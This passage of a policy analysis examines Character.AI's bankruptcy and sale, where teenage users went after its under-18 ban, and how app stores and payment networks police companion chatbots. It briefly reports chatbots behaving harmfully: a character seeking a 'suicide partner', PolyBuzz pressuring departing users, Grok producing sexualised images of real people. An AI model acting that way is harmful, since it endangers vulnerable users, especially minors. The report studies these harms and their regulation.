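Computing costs are a better explanation, but not a complete one. The bill averaged $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, before falling to about $7 million in 2026. In January 2024, when the company still allowed teenagers and had no advertising, subscriptions would have covered about 4% of an average month's computing. By August 2026, total revenue covered about 85%. The company came closer to covering its computing costs while it was tightening its rules.

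Even if computing had been free, however, the company would still have lost about $2–3 million that month, because its other costs came to more than $7 million. A small rival with few staff wouldn't have had most of those costs. Some of the money went to safety, including the pay of Character.AI's 37 trust and safety staff. The papers don't separate safety spending from the rest, but it must have been a fairly small part of the total, since the entire payroll was only $2.5 million a month.

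### Lawsuits and investors

The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure, and it had settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the reconstruction above supports Koebler's point that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. Even if "everything else" had been entirely lawyers' fees, which it can't have been, the company would still have lost more than $3 million in August without them.

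Litigation probably did more damage by deterring investors. A company that loses $8 million a month can continue for years if lenders and investors keep funding it, as many AI companies do. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. According to AiNews, it later considered a sale or a new round of "a few hundred million dollars" at a similar or better valuation, apparently before it announced the ban. Adams said lawsuits and regulators had put investors off, and the company never raised the money.

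This makes it harder to blame the bankruptcy on strict rules. The families' lawsuits concerned what happened while children could still chat freely with the characters. To the extent that litigation caused the bankruptcy, the company failed because it had been too loose with minors, and the ban came too late to help. In the game, L arrives in the same month as the user who causes it, whereas Character.AI faced most of the costs years after the users arrived.

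### Departing staff and weaker models

Well before Character.AI tightened its rules, both its founders returned to Google, which agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion to license the company's technology. About 70 people remained to run the business, AiNews reported. Character.AI had trained its own models, and its investors had liked the idea that users' conversations would improve them. After the Google deal, it began moving to open-source models, according to Futurism.

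Adams presented this change as a way to save money. The company ran its models on cheaper chips and adapted open models instead of building new ones. That would help explain both the smaller computing bill and the complaints about bland characters. It also left Character.AI with less to set it apart, because rivals could offer similar writing with fewer restrictions. Its strict rules may therefore have put it at a greater disadvantage than they had when its models were better than everyone else's.

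More employees quit later because, the company said, they "began questioning Character's long-term viability". Their departures look more like a result of the financial trouble than its cause, though they probably made it worse. The previous chief executive also left before the filing, to work for Disney.

On this evidence, the main cause was that the product had never earned enough to cover its costs, and lawsuits made investors unwilling to keep covering the difference. Weaker models probably made recovery harder. Strict rules may have slowed the company's growth, but the accounts contain no evidence that looser ones would have closed a gap of $8 million a month. At August's costs, the company would have had to roughly quadruple its subscription revenue to close that gap with subscriptions alone.

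### The auction

Buyers valued the app more highly than its losses might suggest. The day after the bankruptcy filing, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A licence alone would not have kept the platform running. On 4 November, the court approved auction rules, which the company published in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

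Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC then signed a $10 million agreement on 16 November to buy the app itself, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, more than triple the earlier price (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, and the deal covered 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney kept its licence at the original price.

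The two bids total about 5% of investors' 2023 valuation of the company. The winning bid for the app equals about six months of the app's revenue. Still, the company also named a reserve buyer, Immersive Holdings, so at least two bidders wanted to own a strict companion app with no teenage users.

Neither sale was final on 6 December, when Faisal (2026) wrote about them in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The court was to decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December whether they could go ahead, and the company hoped to complete them around the end of the month. PYMNTS reported that forty state attorneys general had asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions.

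Smirks and Pangs has existed only since November 2026 and belongs to an investment fund, Octave Fund I, so it has no record of running a chatbot. It has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, and under the agreement it won't receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. That leaves it with adult users, many of whom dislike the filter, and an app that costs much more to run than it earns. Charging verified adults for explicit role-play would be an obvious way to raise money. If the new owner does so because customers are leaving for more permissive apps, that will be better evidence of a race to loosen the rules than the bankruptcy was.

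## Where do users go after one app tightens, and does harm fall?

Shortly before Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that it would be "really sad for the industry" if those teenagers moved to less responsible platforms. He was describing displacement, in which users leave a firm that tightened its rules for one that did not, and the harm linked to their use moves with them. If enough users move to apps that are harmful enough, a stricter rule can increase total harm.

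Teenagers who lost access could keep using what the app still offered, such as a feed of AI-generated videos. They could also get around the ban, move to another app or give up companion chatbots. Nobody has published how many did each, so the evidence has to come from interviews with developers, rough traffic figures and research on a different industry.

### Recruiting on Reddit

In June 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published the most detailed account of the small sites trying to attract these users. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four people who had built their own.

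After the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives, and developers went there to recruit them. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages and also promotes the site on Discord. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He described HereHaven's core users as "16 to 25, give or take", so by his own account they include minors.

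Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter alone, said he got his first 10,000 users by commenting on a few Reddit posts and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. He has sold the platform, which he says now has 100,000 users. He said most chats were romantic or sexual role-play and that users were "on the younger side". OpenCharacter didn't collect users' ages, so nobody knows how many were children.

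Many of the platforms checked age only with a tick-box. The Bureau found a popular character seeking a "perfect suicide partner", and another, an uncle, promising to love the user in a "twisted and forbidden way". Even JanitorAI, a large and permissive site, appears to forbid both in its written rules.

Developers could also read users' private chats. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companion, but Campo could open every conversation and photo. About a third of the photos were tagged "intimate". Luong had read many of OpenCharacter's chats and found them "quite disturbing".

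Large firms can put private chats at risk too. Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* that state officials opposed the sale of Character.AI's chat histories, which they said included explicit conversations with children. The buyer has agreed not to take data from under-18s, but that may not protect a child who registered as an adult.

The Bureau's interviews show that developers tried to recruit Character.AI's users and that some switched, but not how many. Luong's 100,000 may include people who tried the site once, and some of his early users may have left Character.AI over its filter before the ban. Teenagers who gave up chatbots would also be hard to find this way, because they had no reason to ask on Reddit for an alternative.

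The small sites seem to have few users compared with the number of teenagers affected. State attorneys general cited 2.1 million US Character.AI accounts with a declared age under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Even if all 100,000 OpenCharacter users had come from that group, they would make up less than 5% of it, and Seewa AI's 400 or so users would make up about 0.02%.

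### Traffic before and after the ban

Character.AI's website had about 184 million visits a month when the ban began, according to the Similarweb data that Jones cites. Synaptic's *Market overviews* puts it at 195 million in early 2026. The two figures may have been measured differently, so the 6% increase may not reflect real growth, but there is no sign of a collapse in traffic.

Teenagers could still have left in large numbers. Similarweb doesn't report under-18s separately, so growth among adults could hide a drop among teenagers, and its counts of website visits exclude use of the mobile app. Some teenagers probably also stayed on the full version. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), weak enforcement made it easy to sign up with a false age.

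Character.AI's monthly users fell from about 20 million when Anand announced the ban to 12 million a year later. The number had also been 20 million in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, so growth may have stalled before the ban. The ban was also one of several changes that annoyed users.

Those who remained may have been using the app more. TIME reported that the average user spent 70 to 80 minutes a day on it in November 2025, and the bankruptcy declaration put the figure at 120 minutes. The average would rise if casual users left and devoted ones stayed, but the company may also have changed how it measured use.

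Synaptic also lists 97 million visits for JanitorAI and 49 million for PolyBuzz, together three quarters of Character.AI's total. Without matching figures from before the ban, we can't tell whether either site gained from it, but teenagers clearly had large alternatives as well as small ones. Users also helped each other switch. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* sorted Reddit posts about Character.AI into themes, one of which covered moving to other platforms and the migration tools that users had built.

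### The displacement condition

Suppose that each user of an app suffered an average harm of h0 before it tightened its rules. Harm then falls to h1 for users who stay. A share s of users moves to a rival where the harm is h2, and a share q quits altogether and suffers no further harm. Total harm falls if

(1 − s − q)·h1 + s·h2 < h0

As an invented example, let h0 be 10, h1 be 4 and h2 be 16. If nobody quits, average harm after the change is 4 + 12s, which is less than 10 as long as fewer than half of the users move. If 20% quit, average harm is 3.2 + 12s, and the policy reduces harm as long as fewer than about 57% move.

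The answer depends heavily on how much worse the rival is:

| Harm per user on the rival (h2) | If nobody quits, total harm falls when |
|---|---|
| 10 | Anyone stays |
| 16 | Fewer than 50% move |
| 28 | Fewer than 25% move |
| 64 | Fewer than 10% move |

The same formula applies when an app closes, as Character.AI would have done without a buyer. Everyone who doesn't move to a rival then quits, and with h2 at 16, total harm falls if fewer than 62.5% move. These cases all assume that rivals stay open, unlike in China's market-wide shutdown.

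Averages can mislead here because the users who move may be the ones most at risk. Suppose 10 of an app's 100 users suffer a harm of 55 each and the other 90 suffer 5 each, for an average of 10. The app then adopts stricter rules, which cut harm by 60%, to 2 each, for the 90 who stay. The 10 vulnerable users move to a rival that is 60% more harmful, so their harm rises to 88 each. Total harm rises from 1,000 to 1,060, even though only a tenth of the users moved.

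Quitting may also do some harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) is a study of teenagers' accounts of relying on companion chatbots. Some of the teenagers described age restrictions as losing something that had helped them cope. They could support stronger protection, including limits on sexual content, and still object to losing emotional and creative support overnight. If quitting were as harmful as staying on the stricter app (4 in the example), the cut-off would return to 50% no matter how many people quit.

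Withdrawing access gradually might reduce that harm. Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before the ban, and Jones reports that the company let some heavy users keep an hour a day for a few more weeks. The gradual withdrawal gave users time to adjust, but also to look for another app.

### Age checks on pornography sites

The best measurements of displacement come from pornography sites. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the sites' content was pornographic. More than 20 other states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly every other state with such a law. XVideos, a Czech rival, ignored the laws.

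Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to measure how people responded to age-verification laws. They compared states that had passed these laws with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without them, based on states that had no such laws. They registered their predictions in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

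| Search term | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub (complied) | −51% |
| XVideos (did not comply) | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |

The first two changes don't cancel out, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. If there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before a law, there would be about 147 and 148 afterwards. XVideos would have gained 48 of the 153 searches that Pornhub lost, or just under a third, and the total would have fallen by about a quarter.

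*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives separate results for Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open. The state's age check could confirm that someone was over 18 without revealing who they were. Searches for Pornhub still fell about as much as across all the states, and searches for XVideos rose. The increase in VPN searches was small enough that it could be chance. Even a fairly private age check therefore seems to send many people to a site without one.

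Searches are an imperfect measure of use, because people can also reach a site by typing its address or using a bookmark. The two sites made up only about 40% of the market, and the data didn't include users' ages, although the laws were meant to protect minors. A search for "VPN" also doesn't show that the person used one to reach Pornhub.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had more direct evidence. They used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users, which captured visits even when people used a VPN. Among the 25 leading sites, half of all viewing time was already on sites that never complied. The time that people had spent on the compliant sites divided as follows:

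| What happened to time on compliant sites | Share |
|---|---|
| Continued, probably through a VPN | 59% |
| Moved to non-compliant sites | 21% |
| Stopped | 21% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Almost all the time that users moved went to XVideos and XNXX, two of the largest sites. Brown and colleagues also tracked more than 200,000 other adult sites and found no meaningful shift to fringe sites. If companion users behave similarly, JanitorAI and PolyBuzz matter more for displacement than Seewa AI.

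To fit these results, the formula must also include people who get around a block, since they still use the old product and suffer the same harm. With the same invented values, average harm would be about 0.59 × 10 + 0.21 × 16 = 9.3, a fall of only 7%. Evasion limits the benefit more than displacement does. Because users gave up as much time as they moved to the rival, total harm would fall as long as the rival was less than twice as harmful as the old product.

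Companion apps differ from pornography sites in ways that could change these shares. One free video site can easily replace another, but a new app doesn't have the user's old companion. That could keep people from moving, or make them try harder to get back into the old app. Users also get around the restrictions differently. A VPN can bypass a site's block on users in a particular state, while a teenager on Character.AI had to give a false age and, later, get past stronger checks.

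The panel also contained only adults. Those aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in those without. Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive.

They also cite a closer parallel to one firm tightening its rules on its own. Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders after a newspaper article about child abuse material. Madio and others found that some of its traffic moved to competing sites.

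### A small fringe or a race to the bottom?

Meetali Jain called the contest for Character.AI's former users "a race to the bottom", and she has good reason to worry about the small sites. Her organisation has heard from hundreds of people and families about chatbot harms, including suicide and sexualised interactions with children. A site that earns $100 a month can't compensate people for such harm, and its founder may be the only person there to notice it.

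A fringe of small sites may still do less total harm than one large, lax service. Suppose that 5% of Character.AI's teenagers moved to small sites and the rest stayed under the stricter rules. If those rules cut harm per user from 10 (h0) to 4 (h1), total harm would rise only if the small sites were more than 12 times as harmful per user as Character.AI had been. A large service can also reach children who would never search Reddit for an alternative.

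This reply is weaker if most of the teenagers who left went to other large apps. PolyBuzz, for example, pressured departing users more than twice as often as Character.AI in De Freitas and colleagues' tests. It is also weaker if the few who reach the fringe are the most vulnerable, as in the example with 100 users.

A rise in total harm wouldn't show that firms were loosening their rules in response to each other. Most of the small sites seem to have opened with weak checks. The only rule change the Bureau describes at the four developers' sites is that AICHIKI raised its minimum age. Character.AI kept its ban while these sites were recruiting its users. So far, this looks more like newcomers serving people whom a strict firm turned away than a race to loosen rules, although it may still be bad for those people.

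Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots for the research company Graphika, doubts that restrictions can remove the demand. She told the Bureau that some users were forming communities to teach each other how to build chatbots without safeguards. Someone who left Character.AI for a home-made companion would not appear in any app's traffic, so a researcher could easily mistake them for someone who had quit.

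## How much power do app stores and payment companies have?

A user who leaves a strict app for a permissive one will often download the new app from the same store and pay with the same card. Stores and card networks are intermediaries, firms that apps depend on to reach or charge their users. An intermediary can stop a race to the bottom because it can set one rule for every rival, so no app loses users by obeying.

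In the two-app game at L = $3, loosening first raises an app's monthly profit from $450 to $490. Suppose that a store bans permissive apps, and that an app earns nothing in a month when the store catches it. Loosening first stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds about 8% a month. If both apps are already permissive, the chance has to exceed about 23% before either would tighten alone. (This ignores any users an app gains when the store removes its rival.)

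The store's threat is weaker against an app that also earns money through a website, which the store doesn't control. If half of a permissive app's profit comes from its website, those two figures double to about 16% and 46%. The store's power depends on how often it catches apps that break its rules and how much business those apps can do elsewhere.

App stores and payment companies may have a lot of power over companion chatbot firms. Companion apps took in $82 million through the stores in the first half of 2025, or about $164 million at an annual rate. Qian and colleagues' estimates imply that dedicated companion platforms take in about $1.1 billion a year. If both figures are roughly right, the stores handled only about 15% of the revenue, though the larger figure involves a lot of guesswork.

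### Apple's and Google's rules

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material", which includes explicit descriptions as well as pictures, so a chatbot that writes a detailed sex scene breaks the rules. Developers are responsible for any chatbot they offer. They must filter objectionable material, let users report it, and keep minors away from anything above the app's age rating. They can rely on the age users declare.

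Apple makes an exception for "incidental" adult material in user-made content from a website. An app can show this material if the app hides it by default and users turn it on through the website. This suits firms that run a strict app beside a looser site. Apple also requires every app's icon, screenshots and previews to meet the standard for a 4+ rating, which may be why Kindroid's store listing is much tamer than its reputation.

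Google's policy on AI-generated content covers apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. These apps must prevent the chatbot from producing content that Google Play restricts and let users report offensive replies without leaving the app. Google holds developers responsible for what their AI produces, and its general rules ban pornography. In August 2026, Google (2026) reminded developers that generative AI apps face extra review requirements aimed at intimate images made without the subject's consent.

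On paper, neither store allows explicit role-play. But Chai, which sent Brigham and colleagues an explicit message, was in both stores.

Apple's rules are much more detailed about sex than about self-harm. Apple may reject an app that risks physical harm, but it has no specific rule on how a chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal.

### Apple's 18+ rating for romantic companions

On 2 November 2026, Apple announced a new age-rating category, "Dating and Relationships", for dating apps and any app with "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". These apps will get a minimum rating of 18+. According to Apple's developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, developers have to declare such features when they next update an app or change their answers to the rating questionnaire. The deadline for all apps is 12 January 2027.

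Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* defines a virtual companion broadly, as a persistent character, avatar or conversational partner. The companion's romantic exchanges count whether a person scripted them or a model generated them. Tech Times UK reports that the rating applies even if romance is a small part of the app.

| What the developer declares | Apple's minimum rating |
|---|---|
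| Infrequent sexual content | 13+ |
| Frequent suggestive themes | 16+ |
| Frequent sexual content | 18+ |
| A companion that engages in romance or sex | 18+ |
| Any graphic sexual content | Unrated, so barred from the store |

Under the new category, an app that offers even a nonsexual romance is rated 18+. Without it, a developer who described an app's sexual content as infrequent could get a 13+ rating.

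The change may make little difference to the best-known companion apps. Character.AI and Replika were already rated 17+, and Apple has not confirmed their new ratings. The change could matter much more for apps with low ratings. *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect*, a campaign document from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, lists AI Friend and Chatti at 4+ and Otherhalf AI at 12+. Grok, which offers AI companions alongside its general chatbot, was rated 13+ in January 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

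### What a rating does

A phone's parental controls use apps' age ratings. A parent who has limited a child's phone to apps rated 16+ or below will block an 18+ companion app without needing to know it exists. If nobody has set up those controls, the rating may be only a label. FoxData's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines*, a blog post from a company that sells services to app developers, reports that people in Australia, Brazil and Singapore must confirm their age before downloading 18+ apps.

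An age rating does not change what the chatbot will write. It could remove a reason for restraint, because once an app is rated 18+ for mild romance such as hand-holding, its developer can add erotic dialogue without getting a worse rating. The next limit is graphic content, which would get the app removed from the store. But a firm that wants teenage customers now has a good reason to remove all romance. The market will probably split further into romance-free apps for teenagers and adult-rated apps for everything else.

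The system also depends on developers describing their own apps accurately, because Apple calculates the rating from their answers to a questionnaire. Apple's guidelines tell developers to answer honestly, and a developer who deceives the reviewers can lose both the app and the account.

The penalty for not answering Apple's questionnaire may be mild. A developer's forum post, *Apple's age rating deadline*, quotes an Apple email saying that developers who missed the 31 January 2026 deadline for an earlier version would be unable to submit app updates. The same penalty would matter less to companion firms than to most others, because a firm can loosen its system prompt without updating the app.

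A parent can learn fairly little from Apple's approval of an app, because Apple reviews the app the developer submits, and the chatbot inside it can behave differently a week later.

### How the stores handled Grok

In January 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. This clearly broke both app stores' rules, so it was a good test of whether the stores would enforce those rules against a large, well-connected company.

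Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the stores' inaction with how quickly they removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement when the Department of Homeland Security pressured them. Twenty-eight organisations made the same demand of Google on 14 January in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations Call* (2026).

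Apple was silent in public, but it had been putting pressure on xAI in private. NBC News later obtained the letter that Apple sent to the senators on 30 January, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store over deepfake* sets out what it contained:

1. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its guidelines, and demanded a plan for moderating content.
2. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough".
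3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had largely fixed its problems but that Grok had not.
4. Apple rejected the new Grok and warned that it could remove the app.
5. xAI made more changes, and Apple approved a later version.

xAI announced several restrictions that month. It limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to pictures of real people, and blocked image generation in some places. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) credits Apple with instigating the changes. That may be too generous, because politicians and campaigners were attacking xAI at the same time, and the account comes from a letter in which Apple was defending itself to its critics. But a threat of removal would have cost xAI access to every iPhone user who didn't already have the app, so it probably had some effect.

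By April, after the fix, Grok's users were posting far fewer sexualised images on X, but NBC News found that the chatbot could still make similar ones if users changed their prompts. Neither account describes comparable action by Google.

When Common Sense Media assessed Grok in a report dated 22 January, Apple still rated the app 13+ and Google rated it "Teen", even though Apple was threatening to remove it for sexual content.

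### Smaller developers

The stores treated smaller developers more harshly once someone had pointed them out. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research and campaign group, searched both stores for "nudify" apps, which make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. It found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Both companies asked for the list. Apple then said it had removed 28 of the apps, and Google removed 31, according to the group's *Broken Promises*.

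xAI got several chances to fix its app, while many of these developers lost theirs within days. However, the stores had approved all of the apps in the first place, and acted only after an outside group had done the searching.

Nudify apps remained in the app stores after earlier removals. *Dangerous by Design*, an April follow-up by Tech Transparency Project, found nudify apps with a combined 483 million downloads and over $122 million in lifetime revenue. The stores had rated 31 of them suitable for minors. Indicator's *most faceswap apps in the apple and google stores could be used* describes a separate test by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, in which 109 of 155 face-swapping apps could make nonconsensual nudes and another 16 blocked only some attempts.

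The stores also earn money from apps that break their rules. Apple and Google typically take 15% to 30% of what users spend in an app, so $122 million in sales could have brought them between $18 million and $37 million. That is tiny for either company and is unlikely to explain weak enforcement by itself. But searching harder for these apps would mean paying for more reviewers and losing commission.

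In October 2026, Apple tightened its guidelines. They now explicitly require apps to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones, and include a separate rule against apps that change their behaviour after approval. Apple said that in the previous year it had blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse.

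Tsai (2026) points out in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that Apple's rules already banned nudification apps, so stricter wording won't help if reviewers can't detect them. He quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and websites posing as everyday services such as language lessons. When opened, the apps contacted a server that selected either the innocent version or the explicit one. People who arrived from an ad on Meta's platforms could get the explicit version, while an Apple reviewer who opened the app directly might have seen only the innocent one.

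The developer of a companion app could get around app store review by simply loosening the system prompt afterward. Even if the prompt stayed the same, a reviewer who sends only a few messages could easily miss explicit replies.

### How a card payment works

Suppose a user buys a $10 monthly subscription on a companion app's website.

1. The site sends the card details to a **payment processor**, such as Stripe, which handles the technical side of the payment.
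2. The processor passes the request to an **acquiring bank**, which accepts card payments on the site's behalf.
3. The acquiring bank sends it through a **card network**, usually Visa or Mastercard.
4. The network asks the **bank that issued the card** to approve the payment.
5. The money comes back along the same route, and the companies involved take their fees.

The card networks usually deal with the site indirectly, through a chain of contracts. Their rules bind the acquiring bank, which writes them into its contract with the processor, which writes them into its contract with the site. Fines pass down the same chain, so each company has a reason to be a little stricter than the one above it.

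In an invented example, a processor makes $100 a month in profit from a small role-play site but faces a $25,000 fine if the site breaks a payment network's rules. One fine would wipe out more than 20 years of profit. The processor would probably drop the site at the first sign of trouble, even if the content was legal and the network would have tolerated it. This is a kind of over-refusal in which a processor refuses a business, rather than a chatbot refusing a message.

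Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks to make sure that adult sites verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in their content. The sites must also review content before publishing it and resolve complaints within seven business days. Visa treats adult content as a high-risk category that needs extra checks. These rules make sense for films of real people but fit companion chatbots badly, because fictional characters have no identity documents and nobody can review a reply before the model has written it.

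Stripe refuses to process payments for most pornography, including written material. A firm that sells explicit chat therefore often needs a specialist processor, which charges more because its clients have more disputed payments and attract more scrutiny from card networks. Rates of 5% to 15% are common.

| How the user pays $10 | Fee | The firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| In an iPhone app, standard commission | $3.00 | $7.00 |
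| In an iPhone app, small developer's commission | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| On a website, ordinary processor (2.9% plus 30 cents) | $0.59 | $9.41 |
| On a website, specialist processor at 10% | $1.00 | $9.00 |

In the two-app game, a high-risk fee works like an increase in L. At L = $3, an extra 57 cents per user would be enough to stop an app from loosening first. A specialist processor charging 10% adds only 41 cents, so an app would still loosen. A 15% charge adds 91 cents, which would prevent this, but two apps that were already permissive would stay that way, because reversing that would take $1.60.

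The table also shows that even a fairly expensive specialist processor can charge less than Apple. A permissive firm that moves its paying customers from the App Store to the web escapes the store's content rules and may keep an extra $2 of every $10. Fees alone are therefore a weak deterrent, and the bigger threat to a firm is losing card payments altogether.

### Civitai, Steam and itch.io

The clearest examples of that threat come from neighbouring industries. Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and use them to make pictures, many of them sexual. Valve's Steam is the largest store for PC games, and itch.io is a smaller one popular with independent developers.

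| 2025 | Civitai | Steam | itch.io |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment pressure | Card processor withdrew on 23 May | Processors and banks objected to some adult games | Processors reviewed its adult content |
| New rules | Banned several sexual themes in April, then models of real people in May | Banned content that could break payment companies' rules, in mid-July | Hid all adult content from search on 24 July |
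| Effect | Lost ordinary card payments but stayed open | Removed adult games, many involving incest | Thousands of works became hard to find |

Civitai lost its payment processor even though it had tightened its rules the month before, partly to satisfy payment companies. It announced on 20 May that the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content. Users could still pay by other means, including cryptocurrency. The site later brought back card payments for a separate in-site currency that could be spent only on non-explicit images, so the rules users face now depend on whether they pay by card or cryptocurrency.

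Steam had much more to lose. Valve said it was removing the games because losing payment methods would stop customers from buying anything else in the store. Dropping a few adult games to protect the sales of thousands of ordinary ones was an easy commercial decision.

itch.io quickly hid its entire adult catalogue, around 20,000 works according to press reports, before checking which ones were a problem. Creators who had broken no rule lost visibility too. On 31 July, itch.io began restoring free adult works to its search results, but paid ones had to wait while it looked for processors willing to handle them. According to itch.io, Stripe blamed its banking partners and said it hoped to support adult content in future.

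Collective Shout, an Australian group, had campaigned against both game stores. In April 2025, it objected to *No Mercy*, a game featuring sexual violence, and in July it published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving the stores that sold such games. These companies had the most power over the stores, and the group got results within two weeks.

It remains unclear who made the decision. On 1 August, Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, despite Valve's requests, and that Valve's payment processors and their banks had passed on the objections. They had cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a broadly worded rule can lead cautious banks to demand removals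 that Mastercard never ordered.

No payment dispute involving a companion app is as well documented as these three. Some companion apps' rules look similar, such as JanitorAI's ban on sexual content between blood relatives, but a site could adopt that rule for other reasons. We also shouldn't expect many public disputes, because a founder with 400 users who loses a payment processor may just close the site, and one who wants to keep a processor has little reason to complain publicly.

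The three cases suggest which companion firms would give in to pressure first. Steam gave up its riskiest games because it earned most of its money from other things. A company like Character.AI, with subscriptions, advertisers and a place in both app stores, is in a similar position. A site that sells only explicit role-play would lose its whole business by complying, so it will look for another way to get paid. Pressure from payment companies therefore tends to push explicit content out of general services and into specialist ones. This limits a race among the large firms to relax their refusal rules, but does much less to stop permissive newcomers from attracting the users those firms turn away.

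### Ways round

A firm that loses one intermediary can usually find a substitute, although each has drawbacks.

**Websites** are the simplest way around app stores. Apple tells developers who don't like its rules that "there is always the open Internet". People browsing an app store won't find a website, but a firm that recruits users on Reddit and Discord doesn't depend on that.

In the European Union and Japan, iPhone users can install apps from **other app stores**, where only some of Apple's guidelines apply. Apple's rules on honest age ratings and on restricting minors' access to chatbots still apply there, but its ban on pornography does not. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store.

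Specialist payment processors have served pornography sites for decades. They rely on Visa and Mastercard, so they enforce the networks' rules, but they know those rules well and are less likely to overreact to lawful content.

Taking payment in **cryptocurrency** lets a firm avoid the card companies entirely, but it is a nuisance for people who don't already own some, and many will give up before paying for a $10 subscription. It is most useful to firms whose customers are very keen or have nowhere else to go.

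Payment companies have little power over a site that doesn't charge its users. A site can more easily go without charging if users connect their own accounts with an outside model supplier, because it doesn't have to pay for the computing and so needs much less revenue. The model supplier's rules then matter more.

These routes require some money or expertise, which modestly limits the number of permissive apps. They also lead users away from places with oversight. A teenager who can't find an explicit companion in the App Store might give up, or might end up on a site where the age check is a tick-box and the founder reads the chats.

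### Private rules for lawful speech

Critics object that a few private companies can make lawful explicit fiction very hard to sell. Outside China, Visa and Mastercard handle most card payments, and Apple and Google control nearly all phone app stores. Their decisions can have as much effect as a law, but nobody votes on them and the people affected often can't appeal. The itch.io case supports this objection, because creators of lawful work lost sales in a dispute about other people's games.

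App stores and payment companies can argue that they have rights too, just as a bookshop may decline to stock erotica and a bank may prefer not to be associated with it. That argument is good for one bookshop among many, but much weaker for a payment network that almost every shop needs.

Payment companies can be sued over what they help to sell. In 2022, a US judge allowed a woman to pursue a claim against Visa over payments to the owner of Pornhub, which had hosted a video of her as a child. A company that could be liable for illegal material has to be able to refuse customers who don't control it. That legal risk justifies requiring age checks and a ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, but it doesn't justify removing a lawful story because a bank finds it embarrassing.

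The rules that app stores and payment networks apply to companion chatbots combine age checks with bans on explicit content, but the two have different effects. Requiring every app to check ages properly would protect children and stop firms from competing through lax checks. Banning explicit scenes mainly restricts adults and drives them to sites with weaker checks. Yet Apple bans explicit descriptions while accepting a self-declared age.

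US policy has begun to oppose refusals based on reputation. On 7 August 2025, three weeks after Steam changed its rules, President Trump signed the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. In it, he directed bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to criticise banks' choice of customers. He also ordered them to look for institutions that had turned customers away because of their politics, their religion, or lawful business that the institution disfavoured for political reasons.

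The order probably offers explicit chatbots limited protection. A bank can say that it refused a site because of disputed payments or fraud, and that will often be true. The order also deals mainly with regulators and banks, whereas the rule that Valve's processors cited protects Mastercard's own brand.

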